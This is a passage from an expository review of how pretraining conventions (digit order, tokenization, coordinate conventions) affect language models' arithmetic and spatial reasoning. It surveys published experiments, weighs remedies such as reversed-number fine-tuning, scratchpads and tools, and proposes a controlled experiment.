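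With a changed compass, GPT-4's errors fit the familiar reading less closely. Each problem places three objects in a room, in three different directions, and asks for their coordinates. When the compass is rotated by 180 degrees, the ordinary reading puts every object on the wrong side. Working step by step, GPT-4 placed all three correctly in only 9 of 100 rooms, compared with 98 under the default compass. Random placement would succeed in about 17, which points to a systematic error. But GPT-4 placed about 30 per cent of the objects in the other 91 rooms correctly, so it can't have used the ordinary compass throughout. Flipping one axis but not the other would produce errors like these.

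Pretraining data sometimes contains two conventions for the same thing. Wu and colleagues used the image-processing convention as the default, in which the vertical coordinate increases downwards. Swapping north and south gives the convention of many plotting libraries. GPT-4 scored 71 per cent after that swap but 23 per cent after a swap of east and west. PaLM-2 scored higher with north and south swapped (95 per cent) than with the default (84 per cent). Which reading is familiar to a model may therefore depend on the kind of text the prompt resembles.

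Researchers often remove the mismatch before training when they work with dates or with boxes drawn around objects in images. *PATIMT-Bench* (2025) converts its training boxes to the coordinate format that each vision-language model already uses. *PRIMETIME* (2025), which covers dates and times, leaves out months written as ambiguous numbers. This is sensible for building a good model, but it also removes the errors that would reveal a misreading. The order of day and month would make a good test, because a model that kept the wrong order would be right on only 3 per cent of dates. In a non-leap year, swapping the two leaves 12 dates unchanged, turns 132 into different valid dates and makes the other 221 impossible.

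### Grouping digits from the left or the right

Models also learn their tokenizer's convention for splitting numbers during pretraining. Singh and Strouse changed the split at the time of use, without fine-tuning, by adding commas to the prompt. The commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition, even though grouping digits from the right departs from its tokenizer's usual rule. A format in which the place values line up worked better than the familiar one, much as reversed digits helped Llama 2.

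The errors depended on the length of the answer. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, the two groupings did almost equally well, and GPT-3.5 got about 94 per cent of these sums right with digits grouped from the left. When a final carry made the answer longer than both numbers, its accuracy with that grouping dropped to 8.25 per cent. The number of carries made no clear difference.

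In those long answers, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right, and whenever it failed, the fourth digit was wrong. In 8302080+3529456=11831536, that is the 3 after 118, the first digit of the second token. The size of the error varied widely, with only a slight preference for being off by 1. Only the position of the mistake is predictable, and no simple alternative rule for addition explains the errors, so a format can cause systematic errors without giving the model a shortcut reading of the task.

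Another error looks more like the model following a familiar convention. When Singh and Strouse separated numbers into groups of three digits counted from the left, the last group could have only one or two digits, as in 830,208,0. The model sometimes added zeros to the end, as if to complete that group. They noticed this in a few examples and did not count how often it happened.

GPT-3.5 could switch between the groupings if the prompt led it to. When it repeated the problem with commas before answering, it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Singh and Strouse also tested the reverse switch by giving it problems with commas and examples whose answers had the left-hand grouping. After one example, it followed the examples' format in only 13.3 per cent of its answers and kept the commas in the rest. After eight, it followed the format in 98.9 per cent, and its sums became less accurate.

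## Matching the format of pretraining to the later task

A model can work with reversed numbers without its users seeing them. In Zhang-Li and colleagues' system, a program puts every number back into ordinary order before printing it. Developers can therefore choose the notation that suits the model, and they can remove a format mismatch by changing either the pretraining data or the task the model learns later.

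### Pretraining on reversed numbers

Zhang-Li and colleagues would pretrain the model on little-endian numbers from the start. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. Zeng and colleagues came closest, but they varied how many numbers a model was trained on without changing the digit order.

In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 2 and 8 billion weights on 350 billion tokens of web text, and a second model of each size on the same text with all the tokens in reverse order. The reversed models' training loss was only 2.1 to 2.4 per cent higher. They did better than the ordinary models on four of eleven multiple-choice tests, including one of logical reasoning, and worse on the other seven. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the larger reversed model scored 25.3 per cent, compared with 28.8 for the ordinary model of the same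 size. The scoring method also differed, since the ordinary models chose the answer that was most probable given the question, and the reversed models chose the answer that made the question most probable.

Reversing the whole text reverses the order of an equation as well as the digits in each number. With one token per digit, 127+456=583 becomes 385=654+721. The digits are now in little-endian order, but the answer comes before the operands, so the model is trained to predict a problem from its answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained models from scratch on four-digit multiplication, and the models did better when the factors came before the product. Their results suggest that a model can learn language from text in an unusual order almost as well as from text in the usual order, but they don't show that reversed numbers would help it with arithmetic.

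In theory, the order of the digits needn't cost anything. If 5, 8 and 3 are the hundreds, tens and units digits of a number, then

P(5) · P(8 | 5) · P(3 | 5, 8) = P(3) · P(8 | 3) · P(5 | 3, 8)

because both sides equal the probability of 583. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss in either direction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on fully reversed text matched the learning curves of ordinary ones.

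One direction may still be harder for real models. Suppose a sentence gives the population of a town. In the usual digit order, a model with a rough estimate of the population can predict the first digit, but its predictions for the rest will be uncertain. In little-endian order, it has to start with the units digit, which the estimate barely helps it predict, and can use the estimate only at the end.

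Reversal could also make comparing numbers harder. Kreitner and colleagues found that current models compare two ordinary numbers almost perfectly, so they had to add more numbers to make the task difficult. Two random numbers of equal length can be compared by their first digits alone eight times in nine, and reversal moves those digits to the end. This may matter little when both numbers are already in the prompt, because the model can attend to any digit. Yang and colleagues' small models compared reversed numbers perfectly. The risk is greater when the model must write something that depends on size, such as the minus sign in subtraction, before it has worked out the leading digits.

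The practical difficulty is larger. Numbers in ordinary text are big-endian, with the most significant digit first, so a program would have to reverse the digits of every number in the pretraining data. Someone would have to decide how to handle dates, telephone numbers, decimals and software versions, and the model would learn the ordinary convention from any number the program missed. The same program would then have to convert every prompt.

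Developers may get some of the benefit without changing the notation. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that pushes the model's internal representations of numbers towards a chosen geometric shape. In one experiment, this term applied only to numbers in web text, not to the arithmetic problems, which made up 2 per cent of the training data. Accuracy on addition, averaged over the learning curve, rose by 13.0 percentage points in a model with 53 million weights and by 43.5 points in one with 190 million. It rose with all eight random seeds.

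The term has to apply to the right tokens. Average accuracy fell from 63.9 to 31.9 per cent when the term imposed a similar shape for the sum on the token that predicts the answer. A model pretrained on reversed numbers might add better because it represents numbers better, so a higher score alone wouldn't show that matching the formats had helped.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

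To separate these possibilities, researchers could pretrain two models on the same text, one with big-endian numbers and one with little-endian numbers, and fine-tune copies of each in both orders. Let BL be the accuracy of a model pretrained on big-endian numbers and fine-tuned on little-endian ones, and define BB, LB and LL in the same way. The benefit of matching formats is then

½ · [(BB + LL) − (BL + LB)]

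With invented scores of BB = 60, BL = 80, LB = 50 and LL = 90, the formula gives 10 points. If little-endian sums are easier to learn, BL and LL rise equally and the effect cancels out. The same happens if one version of the pretraining text is better for arithmetic in general. The formula works poorly when scores approach 100 per cent, because they have little room to rise. Comparing how many training examples each model needs to reach a fixed accuracy would then be better.

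Two further controls would help. Training a model without pretraining would show how much easier the little-endian task is in itself. Pretraining a model on text without numbers would show how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from language in general. That text should exclude number words as well as digits, since English number words also put the largest part first.

The wrong answers would provide a second test, because each mismatch should produce a different mistake. A model pretrained on little-endian numbers would misread 127+456 as 721+654, get 1375, and write it as 5731.

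| Pretraining | Predicted mistake on 127+456 (big-endian task, correct answer 583) | Predicted mistake on 721+654 (little-endian task, correct answer 385) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-endian numbers | None in particular | 1375 |
| Little-endian numbers | 5731 | None in particular |
| Text without numbers | None in particular | None in particular |
| No pretraining | None in particular | None in particular |

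If both mistakes were common in the first steps of fine-tuning and then disappeared, they would be hard to explain by anything other than the digit order in pretraining. If the 2024 explanation is right, subtraction should also start slowly in the BL model but not in the LL model.

All the models should use one token per digit, because reversing the digits in longer tokens changes the tokens as well as their order. The pretraining text also needs enough arithmetic for the models to learn addition before fine-tuning. Otherwise they'd have no strong habit to carry over. Zhao and colleagues' Pythia-1B, for instance, solved none of its sums of four numbers before fine-tuning. Mixing in 2 per cent arithmetic, as in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, would be one way to teach the models addition.

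The experiment would be feasible at a small scale. Zeng and colleagues pretrained each of their 124-million-parameter models on about 48 billion tokens in roughly 48 hours on two GPUs. At that rate, pretraining on three kinds of text with three random seeds each would take about 860 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning would add comparatively little. A negative result at this size wouldn't rule out an effect in Llama-2-13B, which is about a hundred times larger and was trained on far more arithmetic.

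### Choosing tokens to suit the computation

A tokenizer determines both how a model receives a number and how much of the answer it has to produce in one step. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied these separately. They trained transformers with about 3.4 million weights from scratch on additions with answers below 1,000. Some models received each operand digit by digit, and others received it as one token, with a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. For each input format, they wrote the answer either digit by digit or as a single token.

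For 347+231=578, a model that writes digits makes three predictions with ten options each, while a model that writes whole numbers makes one prediction with a thousand options. A random guess at the complete answer is right one time in a thousand in both cases. However, the first model's training loss shows which digits were wrong, while the second model's loss counts 579 and 112 as equally wrong.

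Baeumel and colleagues used little-endian order for the main experiment and padded every number to three digits. They trained 720 models with different random seeds and training settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best models of each type on 500 test problems, in per cent:

| Operands | Answer | Whole answer right | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
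| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 | 96.4 | 92.2 | 85.7 |

They conclude that the differences come from the output tokens and that the input tokens hardly matter. Their learning curves over training steps support this. With one choice of training settings, models that wrote their answers in the same form learned similarly, whatever form the operands took.

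The accuracies in the table fit that conclusion less well. Models that received digits and wrote whole numbers scored 98.9 per cent, very close to the opposite arrangement and far above the 85.3 per cent for models that used whole numbers for both input and output. With favourable settings, using single digits for either input or output was enough for a nearly perfect score. The output tokens may therefore have more effect on how quickly and reliably a model learns than on how accurate it can become.

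#### What the models compute before they answer

Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the digits of the answer from the model's internal activity at the equals sign, before it wrote the answer. In the little-endian models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes could read the units digit but did little better than chance on the tens and hundreds. In models that wrote whole numbers, information about all three digits was available by the last layer. This fits their hypothesis that a model computes what it needs for the next token and is under no direct pressure to compute more.

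They then repeated the experiment with big-endian numbers, where the hundreds digit can depend on a carry from digits that the loss doesn't score until later. The probes found more information about the later digits, as expected. These are their accuracies at the last layer, in per cent, for models that wrote digits:

| Operands | Digit of the answer | Little-endian | Big-endian |
|---|---|---|---|
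| Digits | Second to be written | 11 | 29 |
| Digits | Third to be written | 10 | 13 |
| Whole numbers | Second to be written | 12 | 69 |
| Whole numbers | Third to be written | 18 | 56 |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model might store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Despite the extra work, the best big-endian models that wrote digits also solved every test problem, so reversal was not necessary for three-digit addition. But there are only about 500,000 such problems, and a full training run used 51 million examples, so the models had probably seen nearly every problem outside the test set. The result is therefore weak evidence about learning from 5,000 examples of up to 12 digits, where Llama 2 benefited from reversal.

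This work also matters for earlier comparisons between pretrained models. Llama 2 learned to write numbers one digit at a time and Llama 3.1 up to three at a time, so they had learned different versions of addition before anyone reversed the numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the tokenizer splits numbers, while another 83 compared models with different kinds of number tokens without saying so.

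Single-digit tokens would make it easier to change the digit order later, but long numbers would need more tokens, such as 12 instead of 4 for a 12-digit number. The developer has to make this choice before pretraining, since changing the tokens later can itself lower accuracy, as it did in Llama 3.1.

### Searching for the best output order

For some tasks, nobody knows in advance which order is easiest to learn. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, describe a way to search for one. They rewrite the training answers in many orders and train one small transformer on the mixture for 800 to 1,600 steps. They then measure its loss on each order and keep the orders with the lowest loss. The method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn easy examples first. One run can compare up to 10,080 orders.

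Longer answers have too many possible orders to try them all, so the search first rearranges large blocks of the answer, then changes the order within and between smaller blocks.

One of the test problems turns a list of numbers x into a list y by the rule

yᵢ = max(xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, 0)

with y₁ = x₁. For example, 3, −5, 4 gives 3, 0, 4. In forward order, each new number needs only one input and the previous output. In reverse order, the model has to work through the entire list before it can write the final 4. With lists of 20 numbers, models trained in forward order solved 99.6 per cent of the problems, and models trained in reverse order solved 5.6 per cent. Five similar tasks gave 100 per cent in forward order and less than 10 per cent in reverse.

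The search started from random orders and found the forward order for answers of up to 13 numbers, a length with about 6.2 billion possible arrangements. With more structured starting points, it worked for up to 40 numbers. Success rates rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. On multiplication, the search found the reversed digit order that people had already worked out by reasoning about carries.

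Such a search could also help with addition, because the best order seems to depend on the problem. Reversed answers helped Lee and colleagues' small model add two numbers but slowed Zhao and colleagues' model on sums of four numbers.

However, Sato and colleagues train their models from random weights. On a pretrained model, a format mismatch could lead the same search to choose a worse order, because the search favors orders whose loss falls early. If the model begins by misreading reversed numbers, the familiar order could have a lower loss at first even if the reversed order would do better by the end of training. In Zhang-Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, reversed numbers were already ahead after one epoch, but an epoch is much longer than the first few steps. Training a few of the rejected orders to the end would help check for this problem.

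The search also rearranges only the answer and assumes that the answer's length is fixed. Sato and colleagues exclude natural language because common word combinations give a model clues in almost any order.

### Keeping ordinary numbers and adding working

A developer can instead keep the digits in their usual order and train the model to write out the calculation. In Lee and colleagues' detailed scratchpad for 128+367, the model first lists the digits of both numbers. It then adds 8 and 7, notes the 5 and the carry, and moves one place to the left. When it has finished, it writes 495. The calculation starts with the units, as in the reversed format, but the operands and the final answer keep the digit order that the model learned in pretraining.

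Davinci scored 99.5 per cent on both addition and subtraction with this format. Among the smaller GPT-3 models, Curie scored 99.7 per cent on addition and 92.5 per cent on subtraction. Ada scored 99.8 and 81.5 per cent, compared with less than 4 per cent on each in the ordinary format.

The scratchpad is full of brackets, arrows and letters, so it resembles ordinary arithmetic text no more than a reversed answer does. A pretrained model can evidently learn quickly from an unfamiliar layout if each step is easy enough. The scratchpad's design still matters, since Davinci did badly at subtraction with the simplified version.

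The main drawback of the detailed scratchpad is its length. A three-digit addition takes 281 tokens on average, compared with 13 in the ordinary format and 15 with a reversed answer. The model has to write 258 of those 281 tokens for each problem, but only 5 or 6 in the short formats.

Lee and colleagues' small model learned addition perfectly from 1,000 examples with detailed working, or about 281,000 tokens. Even if it needed 4,000 examples with reversed answers, that would be only 60,000 tokens. Showing the working therefore takes fewer examples than reversing the answers, but more tokens.

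A model can sometimes learn to give correct answers even when the intermediate steps in its training examples are wrong. Lee and colleagues replaced the digit sums and carries in the simplified scratchpad with random values but kept the final answers correct. The small model needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy, so it must have learned to add without relying on the false steps. A model that writes plausible steps may also be getting its answer in another way.

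Written-out steps can make a misreading easier to spot, though. Lee and colleagues gave 8465+3541 to a small model trained on numbers of up to three digits. It copied the numbers as 846 and 351 and added those correctly to get 1197. The answer alone would look like an arithmetic error, but the steps show that the model added the wrong numbers. Similarly, steps that list each column would show whether a model had lined up reversed numbers on the wrong side.

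### Making a new format easier to recognize

If the reversed format is worth keeping, the fine-tuning data can make the convention clearer. One reason to keep it is that an early mistake does less damage. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and checked what their small models wrote next. The third digit was right 81.3 per cent of the time with reversed answers, and never off by more than 1, compared with 49.9 per cent for ordinary answers. Ordinary order did better when the only error was a second digit that was off by 1, giving the right third digit in 99.9 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for reversed order.

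#### Examples that rule out the wrong reading

A training problem such as 47+385, which adds numbers of different lengths and requires carrying, is especially useful because it rules out all three wrong readings described earlier.

Adding more problems that contradict a misreading would help little if the training numbers are already long and random. For numbers of 5 to 12 digits with mixed lengths, 86.3 per cent of additions contradict even the left-aligned misreading. Raising this to 100 per cent would shorten the delay by about 14 per cent in the simple model of competing readings. Nearly every problem already contradicts the ordinary addition reading, so adding more would make almost no difference there.

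The choice matters more for short numbers and for training that begins with easy problems. Such training might start with sums of equal-length numbers that need no carries, which fit both digit orders. It would be better to include a few sums with carries and numbers of unequal length from the first batch.

A small number of informative examples can have a large effect. When Zeng and colleagues included zero in 64 of their 10,000 training problems, the model pretrained on filtered text solved more than 60 per cent of the test problems containing zero. When they included it in 1,024, the model solved more than 90 per cent. These examples filled a gap in the model's knowledge rather than correcting a wrong convention, so the experiment supports the approach only indirectly.

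#### Balanced carries

Lee and colleagues compared random three-digit additions with sets balanced by the number of digits or the number of carries. Both kinds of balancing improved accuracy. Their usual training set contained all 100 one-digit additions, 900 with two digits and 9,000 with three. The models had no pretraining, so the improvement shows the value of practice on rare cases but is not evidence about misreadings. To prevent misreadings, a developer should add sums with long chains of carries without also adding carry-free sums, which can fit the wrong readings.

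#### Markers and labels

A symbol at the start of each problem could mark the digits as reversed. The dollar signs in Lee and colleagues' reversed examples do this, but they were introduced as a substitute for padding numbers with zeros to a fixed length, which had improved accuracy in both digit orders. Their small models had learned no earlier convention, so the benefit can't have come from preventing a misreading. Comparing GPT-3 fine-tuned on reversed answers with and without the symbol would have been a more relevant test, but Lee and colleagues didn't do this.

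Labelling every digit with its place is a stronger measure. With the place labels that Nogueira and colleagues used, pretrained T5 models needed about a tenth as many examples as ones that had not been pretrained to reach 100 per cent accuracy on additions of up to 60 digits. Pretraining can help a lot even when the notation is unusual, as long as the notation makes each digit's meaning explicit. The labels at least double the length of every number.

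Examples in the prompt can also serve as a marker. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on five operations together. It solved 88.0 per cent of additions with no examples in the prompt and about 97 per cent with examples, even when the examples were of sines or square roots. In another test, additions with wrong answers helped a model almost as much as correct ones. The model seems to have used the examples mainly to identify what kind of text to produce. Examples could convey the digit order only if they were correct and included problems on which the readings give different answers.

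### When each option pays

Most people who need exact arithmetic from a current model can let it use a calculator or write a short program. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* recommends tools where reliability is critical, and cites comparing medical doses as an example of a task models have failed. Using a tool is cheaper than retraining a model, and it works for numbers of any length.

However, a calculator prevents only arithmetic errors. If a model misreads reversed data and sends 721+654 to the calculator, it gets back 1375, the sum of the wrong numbers. Someone has to tell the model about the convention, or a program has to convert the numbers first. Where the format is known, conversion is the simplest remedy, because reversing a string of digits takes one line of code.

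Detailed working suits a model that has no tools and does only a few calculations, particularly if someone wants to check the steps. But a million three-digit sums would take about 258 million output tokens with the detailed scratchpad, compared with 6 million with reversed answers. Fine-tuning on reversed numbers therefore makes most sense for a specialized model that has to do that many sums without tools. Its developers could include numbers of unequal length and sums with carries in the training data from the start, and mark the format clearly, since these precautions take little effort.

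The choice of tokens matters mainly to people about to pretrain a model. They can reasonably split numbers into single-digit tokens if exact arithmetic without tools is important enough to justify longer sequences. Searching for the best output order makes sense for a specialized model trained from scratch on a task whose structure is unclear, but addition and multiplication already have well-known candidate orders.

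Pretraining on reversed numbers is the hardest option to justify for a general model. It would affect every number the model reads or writes, just to improve a kind of calculation that a tool can do perfectly. It could make sense for a model that does little besides arithmetic, but such a model could also avoid the mismatch by learning the reversed format from random weights. For now, the strongest reason to pretrain a model this way is to test the 2024 explanation.
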